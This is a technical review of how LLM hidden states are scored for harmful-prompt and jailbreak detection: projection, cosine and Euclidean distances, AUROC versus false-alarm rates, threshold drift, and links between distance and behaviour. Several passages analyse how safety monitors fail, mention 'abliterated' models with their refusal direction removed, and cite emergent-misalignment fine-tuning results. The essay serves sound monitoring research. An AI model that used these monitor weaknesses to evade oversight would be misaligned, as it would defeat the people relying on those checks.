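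Squaring the distances to the two centroids before subtracting them can change the ranking of prompts. The difference of squared distances always ranks prompts in the same order as the projection. The plain difference equals the difference of squares divided by the sum of the two distances. It therefore has the same boundary, but it gives a score closer to zero to any prompt that is far from both centroids.

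*COSMIC* objects that Euclidean distance penalizes the level of a behavior. This is true when prompts are scored only by their distance to the harmful centroid. A prompt at (20, 5) lies further along the harmful direction than either prompt in the table, but it is 10 away from the harmful centroid and so is ranked as less harmful than (8, 6). The difference of squared distances doesn't have this problem, and gives (20, 5) the highest score of the three, 224.

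Projection and cosine with w rank two prompts with positive projections in opposite orders only when the ratio of their norms, larger-projection prompt to smaller, exceeds the ratio of their projections. Here the norms differ by a factor of 3.7 and the projections by a factor of 1.5. If all norms are within 10% of each other, only prompts whose projections are within 10% can change places. This rules out more changes when the projections range from 2 to 20 than when a vector shared by all the hidden states adds 100 to each projection, because projections of 2 and 10 then become 102 and 110, which differ by only 8%. Centering removes the shared amount. It lowers every projection equally, so the ranking by projection stays the same, but the ranking by cosine can change.

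### Scores built from harmless prompts alone

A detector can also work without harmful examples, by flagging prompts that differ from ordinary ones. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* computes the first principal component of the last-token hidden states of 200 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. It then measures the angle between that component and the hidden state of a new prompt. A prompt is more suspicious the further its angle is from the average for ordinary prompts, in either direction.

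The tests covered base, chat and "abliterated" versions of two small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Abliterated models have had their refusal direction removed from the weights. The AUROC was 0.937 to 0.964 for telling 520 harmful AdvBench instructions apart from 520 new Alpaca instructions. It was 1.000 for telling the harmful instructions apart from 250 XSTest prompts, which are harmless but sound alarming.

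Harmful prompts had larger angles than ordinary ones in Qwen3.5-0.8B (about 103° against 67°) and smaller angles in Qwen2.5-0.5B (75° to 78° against 101° to 109°). The paper presents this as an unexplained difference between the model families, but a simpler explanation is that the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If c is a valid component, so is −c, and software chooses between them by a rule unrelated to harm. Flipping the sign changes an angle of θ to 180° − θ, which in Qwen3.5-0.8B would put harmful prompts at about 77° and ordinary ones at about 113°, much as in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Scoring deviations in both directions is sensible whether or not this explanation is right, because it makes the sign matter much less.

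Two of the paper's baselines differ almost only in the choice of distance. One is the cosine distance from the average ordinary hidden state. The other, labeled "L2-norm" in the figures, is the Euclidean distance from the same average, according to the methods section. The paper plots the Euclidean results but gives numbers only for the cosine baseline, whose AUROC was 0.031 to 0.050 below the main method's in Qwen3.5-0.8B and within 0.01 of it in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The main method also measures an angle, but from a different reference direction, so these numbers don't compare cosine with Euclidean distance.

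The paper does report that the Euclidean baseline changes sign across layers, so that at some layers harmful prompts are nearer to the ordinary average than ordinary prompts are. This sounds paradoxical, but it can happen whenever the harmful prompts form a tight cluster. The average squared distances from the ordinary centroid are

ordinary prompts: V₁

harmful prompts: D² + V₂

Here V₁ and V₂ are the total variances of the ordinary and harmful prompts, and D is the distance between their centroids. With V₁ = 100, V₂ = 25 and D = 6, the harmful prompts average only 61. The harmful prompts in this study were tightly clustered, at least by angle, with a standard deviation of 2° to 3°, compared with 10° to 16° for ordinary prompts.

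Much of that tightness may come from punctuation. A follow-up by the same researcher, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), reports that every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop, while almost no Alpaca prompts and no XSTest prompts did. The final punctuation alone separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99. The earlier paper doesn't mention removing the full stops, and it used the hidden state of the last token, which could well have been the full stop.

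The follow-up stripped the punctuation and retested the angle from the average ordinary hidden state. On the five models that both papers tested, the AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.76, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for the equivalent cosine baseline in the earlier paper. The follow-up also used harder test prompts and took the maximum of each coordinate over all tokens, so punctuation may not account for the whole drop. Still, the original figures are poor evidence that angles detect harmful intent without harmful examples.

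### Does dividing by the norm help?

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test on harmful prompts. Its detector finds a harm direction at every layer and takes the cosine between that direction and the last token's hidden state. For harmful prompts, this cosine tended to rise steadily with depth, from near zero in roughly the first eight layers to 0.4 or more at the end, while for harmless prompts it stayed flat or fluctuated. A small classifier then classifies the prompt using seven features of the curve of cosines across layers, such as its final value, its total rise and the layer at which it first becomes unusually high.

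To find each direction, they used linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference of means for the spread within each class. They trained on one dataset, WildGuardMix, and tested on eight benchmarks. They also ran the detector with and without dividing by the norm. The table gives average F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
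| Neither vector scaled to norm one | 84.5 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| Only the direction scaled | 85.1 | 84.8 | 88.0 |
| Both scaled (cosine) | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| Both scaled, plain difference of means | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| Both scaled, random directions | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the hidden state is divided by its norm. This normalization added 1.2 to 1.5 points, more than the 0.5 to 0.8 points gained by replacing the plain difference of means with the adjusted direction. The text gives the gain from normalization as 1.3 to 1.8 points, which matches neither comparison in the paper's table.

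The result favors cosine for this detector, but not necessarily for ranking prompts at one layer. Most of the seven features combine or compare values from different layers, and norms usually grow with depth. Without cosine's division by the norm, the late layers would dominate both the average and the total rise. Dividing every hidden state by the typical norm at its layer would also prevent this, but Mohammad and Bayazıt didn't test that method. They report scores of 84.7, 84.4 and 87.8 for the final layer's cosine alone, but no score for its raw projection.

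The random directions did surprisingly well. On Llama-3.1-8B, they came within two points of one of the paper's baselines, a trained classifier that scored 79.0. Harmful and harmless prompts from these benchmarks evidently differ in many directions, so a good score is weak evidence that a detector has found a direction specific to harm.

Llorente-Saguer also compared scoring by projection with scoring by an angle, using directions trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Across 12 models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, the average AUROC was 0.975 for projection onto the difference of means, 0.982 for projection onto an optimized direction and 0.962 for the angle. But in layers 2 to 20 of the three Qwen2.5 models, the AUROC fell below 0.80 for both projections and stayed above 0.95 for the angle.

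The angle score used a separately trained direction, which was on average 73° away from the difference-of-means direction at the layers chosen for the main results. The comparison therefore changes both the direction and the distance, so it doesn't establish that the norm ruined the projections in those layers.

Massive activations are one possible cause of the collapse. They typically last from an early layer until near the end of the model, and taking the maximum over all tokens would include them in every prompt's vector. Slight variations in a coordinate with a value of several thousand could then outweigh the rest of the projection. Scoring the prompts on each trained direction twice, with and without dividing by the norm, would show whether the norm was responsible.

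*When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison of the two distances, though from outside safety research. It classified the hidden states of dialogues by their nearest neighbors, using either cosine or Euclidean distance. Switching between them changed the AUROC by less than 0.02 in each of three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The standard deviation of the norms was only 9% to 11% of their average in these models, so the choice of distance could make little difference.

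Whether harmful prompts would give the same result depends on how much their norms vary. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) mapped the average norm at each layer and token position for harmless and jailbreak prompts. They describe the maps as broadly similar, especially for Llama and Mistral models, with small differences in particular places. Those differences may partly reflect prompt length, because they padded the prompts to a common length and lined them up by token position. If the jailbreak prompts were longer, as they often are, the later positions could compare real tokens in one class with padding in the other.

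The maps don't isolate the effect of the distance. The study's detector uses features from a tensor decomposition, and the paper doesn't report how well norms, cosine distances or Euclidean distances classify the same prompts. Even if both classes have the same average norm, dividing by the norms, as cosine distance does, can reorder many prompts when norms vary widely within each class.

### Centroids and trained boundaries on unfamiliar prompts

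A detector also has to work on prompts unlike those used to build it. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) tested this on nine chat models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters and seven safety benchmarks. They scored each prompt's last hidden state at every layer in three ways. The first score was the difference between its Euclidean distances to the two centroids. The second was the difference between its average cosine distances to the eight nearest safe and eight nearest unsafe training prompts. The third came from a linear boundary trained with logistic regression. A final classifier combined 13 summaries of each score across the layers.

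They then left out one benchmark at a time, trained on the other six and tested on the missing one. They had marked BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF as hard in advance.

| Score | AUROC, all benchmarks in training | AUROC, tested on a left-out benchmark | AUROC, left-out hard benchmarks | Unsafe prompts caught, left-out hard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to centroids | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
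| Cosine distance to neighbors | 0.942 | 0.874 | 0.789 | 20.2% |
| Trained linear boundary | 0.950 | 0.882 | 0.825 | 33.8% |

In the last column, false alarms are allowed on 5% of the safe prompts. The centroids were clearly the worst on familiar benchmarks. They were the best on unfamiliar hard ones, but beat the trained boundary there by only 0.012 in AUROC.

Sim and Park also measured the separation directly, as the gap between safe and unsafe scores relative to their spread. When a hard benchmark was left out of training, the trained boundary's separation fell from 2.80 on the training prompts to 0.85 on the new ones, while that of the centroid distances fell only from 1.05 to 0.96. The trained boundary had probably picked up on wording or topics peculiar to the training benchmarks, which is harder to do with a difference of two averages.

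The study used Euclidean distance only with centroids and cosine distance only with neighbors, so its results don't show that Euclidean distance works better on new prompts. Nearest neighbors may do badly on an unfamiliar benchmark whatever the distance. Measuring cosine distance to the same centroids would have isolated the effect of the distance. The centroid distances can, however, be compared with a plain projection onto the difference-of-means direction. With a hard benchmark left out, the projection's separation was 1.06 on training prompts and 0.95 on new ones, almost the same as for the centroid distances. This is what the algebra suggests, since the two scores differ only in constants and in whether the distances are squared.

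### AUROC, false alarms and rank correlation

AUROC depends only on how often a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one. Replacing cosine distance to a centroid with the angle, or Euclidean distance with its square, can't change AUROC because the prompts stay in the same order. Replacing projection with cosine can change it, but only if a harmful and a harmless prompt switch places in the ranking. Most such pairs are easy to tell apart and keep their order with either score, so AUROC often barely changes.

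Detectors in use need a low rate of false alarms, and the share of harmful prompts they catch at that rate depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. Suppose that 2% of harmless prompts have hidden states with such large norms that their projections exceed those of all harmful prompts, and that the other 98% score below every harmful prompt. The AUROC is 0.98, but keeping false alarms to 1% requires a threshold above the scores of all harmful prompts, so the detector catches none of them. If dividing by the norm brought the inflated scores below those of the harmful prompts, the detector could catch every harmful prompt at that false alarm rate, although the AUROC would rise by only 0.02.

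Less extreme versions of this appear in real results. Llorente-Saguer's three trained scores all had average AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98, but at 1% false alarms the optimized projection caught an average of 80% of harmful prompts, the difference of means 71% and the angle 61%. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the angle had a higher AUROC than the optimized projection (0.989 against 0.988) but caught fewer harmful prompts (81% against 86%). The uncertainty in both catch rates is larger than the gap between them, so this case doesn't establish which score is better.

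The allowed false-alarm rate also needs a justification. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flags as many harmless prompts as the model refuses, then compares the shares of harmful prompts caught. By this standard, the monitors did no better than the model's own refusals, which would not have been clear from a high AUROC alone.

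Rank correlation compares the scores with a graded measure, such as a human rating of how harmful each prompt is. It also takes into account the order of prompts within a class, which AUROC ignores. For example, two harmless prompts might have severities 1 and 2, and two harmful ones severities 3 and 4. Ranking them 1, 2, 3, 4 gives an AUROC and a rank correlation of 1. Ranking them 2, 1, 4, 3 also gives an AUROC of 1, but a rank correlation of 0.6. Anyone who wants to know which prompt is most harmful needs this kind of test. All the detection studies above use two classes, so none shows whether projection or cosine is better at ranking harmful prompts by severity.

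*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* uses a graded outcome. It fine-tunes models on harmful data such as bad medical advice, then rates how "evil" their answers to 822 unrelated prompts are on a scale of 0 to 100. Prompts that were closer to the centroid of the training prompts, by cosine distance in the original model, tended to get more evil answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the Gemma 3 models trained on insecure code, using Euclidean distance reversed the sign of the correlation. A two-class test with a cutoff chosen afterward could have hidden this reversal, because the score can always be flipped.

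The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well the distance ranks individual prompts. The study sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20 and averaged the evilness in each bin. It appears to have computed the correlations from these averages, and averaging removes most of the noise in individual answers. If the noise is independent and the trend is linear, a correlation of only −0.23 across single prompts becomes about −0.73 across averages of 20. The figure is also somewhat higher because the paper reports the best layer for each model.

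### Thresholds drift when norms change

If every hidden state becomes 10% longer, AUROC doesn't change, because every projection grows by the same factor, but a fixed threshold can fail badly. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), a defense against jailbreaks, scores text by its raw projection onto the refusal direction. It sets the threshold two standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, so that about 97.5% of them should pass.

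Suppose the projections of harmless prompts average 20 and those of harmful prompts average 26, both with a standard deviation of 2. The threshold is then 24. If both classes follow bell curves, a change in all the norms has these effects:

| Change in norms | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| None | 2.3% | 84% | 0.98 |
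| 10% longer | 18% | 98% | 0.98 |

Changes of this size are plausible. In Qwen3-32B, the average norm at one layer was 49% higher for Chinese responses than for Greek ones. A new system prompt or further training might also shift the norms.

The average of 20 causes most of the error because it grows or shrinks with the norms while the threshold stays fixed. If the detector first subtracted the harmless average, and that average scaled with the norms, a 10% increase in the norms would raise false alarms only from 2.3% to 3.5%. But in practice the detector would subtract a stored average computed on the old prompts, which wouldn't scale, so centering helps only if someone keeps updating the average.

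Rescaling a hidden state doesn't change its cosine with w, so it doesn't affect a detector that uses a cosine threshold. But growth in directions perpendicular to w lowers the cosine without changing the projection, so a detector with a fixed cosine threshold could start missing harmful prompts because of added content unrelated to harm.

Operators of any detector can check for drift by tracking the average and spread of its scores on recent harmless prompts, and reset the threshold when these move. Resetting it won't help if the harm direction itself has changed. Llorente-Saguer took the direction from the base version of Gemma-3-1B and applied it to the chat version, whose own direction was 73° away. With the threshold reset for 1% false alarms, the base version's direction caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts, although its AUROC was still 0.92. The chat version's own direction caught 75.1%.

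## Does a large distance mean a large change in behavior?

A large Euclidean or cosine distance between two hidden states doesn't necessarily mean that the model will respond to them very differently, though papers often treat it that way. The model responds much more strongly to changes in some directions than in others. Euclidean distance counts a change of a given length equally in every direction, and cosine distance does the same for all directions perpendicular to the hidden state. A detector doesn't need distance to measure the change in behavior, because it only needs harmful prompts to score higher than harmless ones.

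### Equal distances, unequal effects

Suppose that only two next words are possible, and that the first coordinate of the final hidden state is the first word's logit minus the second's (logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities). At (0, 0, 10), each word has a probability of 50%. Moving to (3, 0, 10) raises the first word's probability to 95%, while moving to (0, 3, 10) leaves it at 50%. Both moves cover a Euclidean distance of 3 and a cosine distance of 0.04.

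Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated hidden states in various directions without changing their norms. Rotating a hidden state by a given angle moves it the same cosine distance and the same Euclidean distance whatever the direction. Yet the output was up to about 70 times as sensitive to some directions as to others, judged by KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ).

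For small changes, the effect on the output has a simple formula. The model computes the logit of token t as the dot product of the final, normalized hidden state with that token's unembedding vector, γ(t). If the hidden state changes by δ, the logit changes by δ·γ(t), and

KL divergence ≈ ½ × variance of δ·γ(t) across tokens

where each token counts in proportion to its probability. At an earlier layer, the researcher first has to carry δ through the remaining layers with a linear approximation. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared such predictions with the measured divergence in 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the median ratio was 1.000. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) cites earlier work on GPT-2 in which only a few percent of the dimensions accounted for most of the effect.

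The formula's weights for the directions vary between hidden states, and the formula fails for large changes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether any fixed set of weights could describe the response to larger changes. They modeled the response as a sum of terms |vᵢ|ᵖ, where vᵢ is the change along direction i. A reweighted Euclidean distance corresponds to p = 2. For directions that represent concepts such as gender or language, p averaged 2.42, compared with 2.03 for random directions.

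The value p = 2.42 is modestly above 2. At that value, a change split evenly between two equally potent directions must be about 6% larger than a change along one of them to have the same effect. If the formula also held for 100 directions, a change split evenly among them would have to be 49% larger.

### Judging a layer by the angle between its input and output

Researchers who want to shrink a model need to know which layers they can remove. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) treats a layer as unimportant if the hidden states entering and leaving it have high cosine similarity. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) show that this can be a very poor way to judge a layer's importance. They criticize a score that averages the cosine distance between a layer's input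 and output over all tokens in a set of texts.

For any dataset of distinct texts and any score ε above zero, there is provably a transformer with perfect accuracy whose lowest-scoring layer has a score of ε, but whose accuracy falls to zero if that layer is removed. The construction needs a small change that later layers amplify (a "snowball effect") and large changes elsewhere that don't affect the answer. For example, a layer might turn (100, −1) into (100, 1), a cosine distance of only 0.0002. If a later MLP depends on the sign of the second coordinate, this change can reverse the answer. Another layer might rotate the hidden state by 60°, a cosine distance of 0.5, within coordinates that don't affect the output. Euclidean distance has the same weakness, since the crucial change has a length of only 2.

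The proof concerns a specially built transformer, so Hinostroza and colleagues also removed layers one at a time from Mistral, Pythia and OLMo and measured accuracy on ten datasets. Layer 16 of OLMo had a low cosine score, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66%. Across the middle 28 layers, the correlation between the score and the loss of accuracy was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. The researchers left out the outermost layers because these are obviously important, and this exclusion probably lowered the correlations.

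They also report that cosine misjudged a layer's importance in 93.8% of cases. That figure overstates the problem because it counts any failure to give a layer its exact rank among 28. Random guessing would fail 96.4% of the time, and even a good measure would often confuse layers of nearly equal importance. The rate for substantial errors alone was 53.6%.

Their preferred measure is the loss of accuracy itself, adjusted for guessing:

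importance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (full accuracy − chance)

If removing a layer lowers accuracy from 80% to 58% on a test where guessing gives 25%, the layer's importance is 1 − (58 − 25)/(80 − 25) = 0.4. By this measure, a layer's importance depends heavily on the task. Layer 14 of OLMo had an importance of about 0.41 on a set of math problems and 0.01 on a set of coding problems, a difference that the cosine scores didn't show.

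To compare the measures in use, they removed 25% of Llama-3-8B, repeatedly taking out whichever part ranked as least important. The table gives the average accuracy on eight benchmarks:

| Measure of importance | Ranking based on each benchmark's own training data | One ranking based on a mix of all eight | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 70.0% | 70.0% | none |
| Loss of accuracy | 67.5% | 65.0% | 4.6 hours |
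| Cosine distance, input to output | 59.5% | 60.1% | 9 minutes |
| Divergence of the model's outputs | 57.4% | 55.4% | 4.8 hours |

Measuring the divergence of the outputs did no better than comparing hidden states by cosine, so the accuracy measure's advantage comes from using the correct answers, not just the output. Using the correct answers also makes the measure sensitive to the choice of data. When Hinostroza and colleagues used it to rank layers on C4, a collection of web text, average accuracy fell to 50.2%, while ranking by cosine kept accuracy near 60% whatever the data.

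### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved hidden states gradually from one prompt to another. They took the last token's hidden states after the first layer, A and B, and replaced A with a blend of the two. They then ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final hidden state had moved:

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

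F stands for the remaining layers, and α runs from 0 to 1 in 50 steps. The other tokens still came from the first prompt.

Janiak and colleagues gradually moved the hidden state for "The house at the end of the street was very" toward the one for the same sentence ending in "was in". The output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. They conclude that the two hidden states lie in separate stable regions with a sharp boundary between them. For prompts with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate, which suggests that both hidden states lie in one region.

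The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts is based on three pairs of each in Qwen2-0.5B, and it was weaker in larger Qwen2 models. The jumps themselves have better support, because Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in Qwen2 and OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and with more training, and untrained models showed almost none. Gemma was an exception in preliminary tests. Janiak and colleagues measured the output by Euclidean distance, which could itself mislead, but the logits of the top predictions followed a similar curve in the three dissimilar pairs.

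Cosine and Euclidean distance both change smoothly along the line between two hidden states, even where the model's behavior changes abruptly. Suppose a model refuses a prompt when its hidden state's projection onto some harm direction exceeds 6. Prompts at 1 and 5 are 4 apart along this direction, and the model answers both. Prompts at 5.8 and 6.2 are only 0.4 apart, but the model answers the first and refuses the second. If refusal works like this, a larger distance between two prompts doesn't mean a larger difference in how the model treats them.

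There is some evidence that moving a hidden state the same distance can change the output a little or a lot, depending on where it moves. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved hidden states around circles centered on the origin, which keeps the norm constant, and measured how fast the output of the next few layers changed. Hidden states from real text lay in basins, where the output changes slowly, separated by barriers where it changes rapidly. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, hidden states from a normal answer and from a refusal fell into different basins along the refusal direction. Moving the hidden state of just the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin made the model refuse. The paper illustrates this effect with only a couple of questions, so it isn't yet clear how general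 the effect is.

In a larger test, they steered English text toward Chinese by adding a vector to each token's hidden state. The vector had either one carefully tuned length or a length chosen for each token so that the hidden state landed in the Chinese basin. On 10,000 tokens from a different source than the tuning data, 8.2% were in the wrong script with the fixed length and 6.6% with the adjusted one. The distance needed to change the output therefore varies between hidden states, though here a single length worked nearly as well.

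Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for covariance, wouldn't reveal the barriers. Artificial hidden states with the same mean and covariance as real ones generally shared a single basin. Because Mahalanobis distance depends only on the covariance, it would be the same function for both.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose replacing the ordinary dot product, which would change both angles and distances. They note that a model's predictions depend only on the dot products of the final hidden state with the unembedding vectors. If you multiply the first coordinate of every unembedding vector by 10 and divide that of every final hidden state by 10, the predictions stay the same. But the hidden states (2, 1) and (1, 2) become (0.2, 1) and (0.1, 2), so their cosine similarity rises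 from 0.80 to 0.99 and the Euclidean distance between them falls from 1.41 to 1.00.

The same argument works for any invertible linear transformation, so the model's predictions can't determine which geometry is right. Park and colleagues therefore add a requirement based on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product is one that makes the vectors for any two causally separable concepts perpendicular.

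To estimate the inner product, they assume that separable concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a randomly chosen word is French doesn't help predict its gender. This assumption leaves a family of possible inner products, and they choose the simplest. They compute the covariance matrix C of the unembedding vectors of all tokens, which requires no prompts, and define the inner product of two unembedding vectors u and v as uᵀC⁻¹v.

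Hidden states need the opposite correction, C instead of C⁻¹, so that their dot products with the unembedding vectors stay the same. For hidden states x and y, this gives

causal cosine similarity = xᵀCy / √(xᵀCx × yᵀCy)

causal distance = √((x − y)ᵀ C (x − y))

Suppose the unembedding vectors have a standard deviation of 5 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, with no correlation. The hidden states (1, 4) and (−1, 4) have a cosine similarity of 0.88 and a Euclidean distance of 2. The correction multiplies each coordinate by the corresponding standard deviation, which gives (5, 4) and (−5, 4), with a cosine similarity of −0.22 and a distance of 10.

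The causal distance is directly connected to the output because it equals the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the differences between the logits that x and y produce. This resembles the formula for KL divergence, except that every token counts equally, however improbable. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, raising only the logit of "Sorry" by 5 gives a causal distance of 0.016, although it could turn an answer into a refusal. Shifting the logits of thousands of implausible tokens could give a far larger distance without changing the reply.

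Park and colleagues tested the inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but related ones, such as different verb forms, formed visible groups. Adding a male-to-female vector to the hidden state made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting the choice between "King" and "king".

However, the near-perpendicularity is weak evidence. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* found the same pattern for opposites such as joy and sadness, for nonsense categories, and even for random, untrained unembedding vectors. Multiplying by C^(−1/2) whitens the unembedding vectors, which spreads them out as evenly as possible, and random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The same objection applies to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which found that 28 contrasts between languages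 were largely separable under the causal inner product. It doesn't apply to the steering results, because they don't depend on perpendicularity.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tried to use the causal inner product to transfer concept vectors between languages in 17 models. It beat a plain alignment method in 50.3% of cases. A version that kept the covariance matrix's eigenvalues but randomized its directions did so in 51.0%. However, they multiplied hidden states by C^(−1/2), which is the correction for unembedding vectors, so the poor result is little evidence against the distance defined above.

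Park and colleagues derive the inner product for the final hidden state and leave intermediate layers to future work. Most comparisons of harmful and harmless prompts use hidden states from the middle layers, so the derivation doesn't cover them.

### Checking a distance against behavior

The simplest check requires no intervention. At each layer, *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) computes the Euclidean distance and the angle between every pair of hidden states, then correlates each with the divergence between the model's final predictions p and q:

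symmetric KL divergence = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)

The rank correlation became stronger with depth. But two prompts that differ at one token usually differ at others too, so the correlation doesn't show that the compared hidden states caused the difference in output.

Swapping hidden states tests more directly whether the difference between them changes the model's behavior. For each pair of prompts, the researcher replaces the first prompt's hidden state at the chosen layer with the second's, runs the rest of the model and compares the output with the first prompt's original output. Swapping only the last token's hidden state in an early layer may have little effect on the output, because attention in later layers can still bring in information from the first prompt's other tokens. Swapping the hidden states of all the chat-template markers that follow the request reduces this problem.

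Blending the two hidden states in about ten steps shows whether the output changes gradually or jumps. A straight-line blend also shortens the hidden state, which makes it easier for later updates to overwrite. Halfway between two perpendicular vectors of equal norm, for example, the norm is 29% lower. Rotating from one direction to the other while keeping the norm fixed avoids the shortening, but tests only the change in direction.

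The measure of behavior should fit the question. KL divergence at the first token of the reply is quick to compute, but it can miss a change from compliance to refusal, because "I can help" and "I can't help" may begin with the same token. It can also be large when the meaning stays the same, as when "Sure" becomes "Certainly". For harmful prompts, the change in refusal rate is more relevant. Measuring it requires sampling several replies before and after each swap, and a rate estimated from 20 replies has a standard error of about 11 percentage points when the model refuses half the time.

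The researcher can then compute the rank correlation of each distance with the change in behavior, using the same pairs for both. Pooling all the pairs can be misleading, because any distance that separates harmful from harmless prompts will correlate with differences in refusal, even if it doesn't capture differences within each group. Computing the correlation separately for harmful pairs, harmless pairs and mixed pairs avoids this. 100 prompts form 4,950 pairs, which aren't independent because each prompt appears in 99 of them, so the researcher should estimate the uncertainty by resampling prompts rather than pairs.

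Moving the hidden state in unrelated directions, as a control, shows how much of the effect comes from moving it at all. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim build these directions by averaging 30 differences between randomly paired hidden states, which keeps the natural covariance but removes any common concept. If moving a harmless prompt's hidden state equally far in these directions causes as many refusals as moving it toward that of a harmful prompt, the refusals aren't evidence that the distance measures harmfulness.
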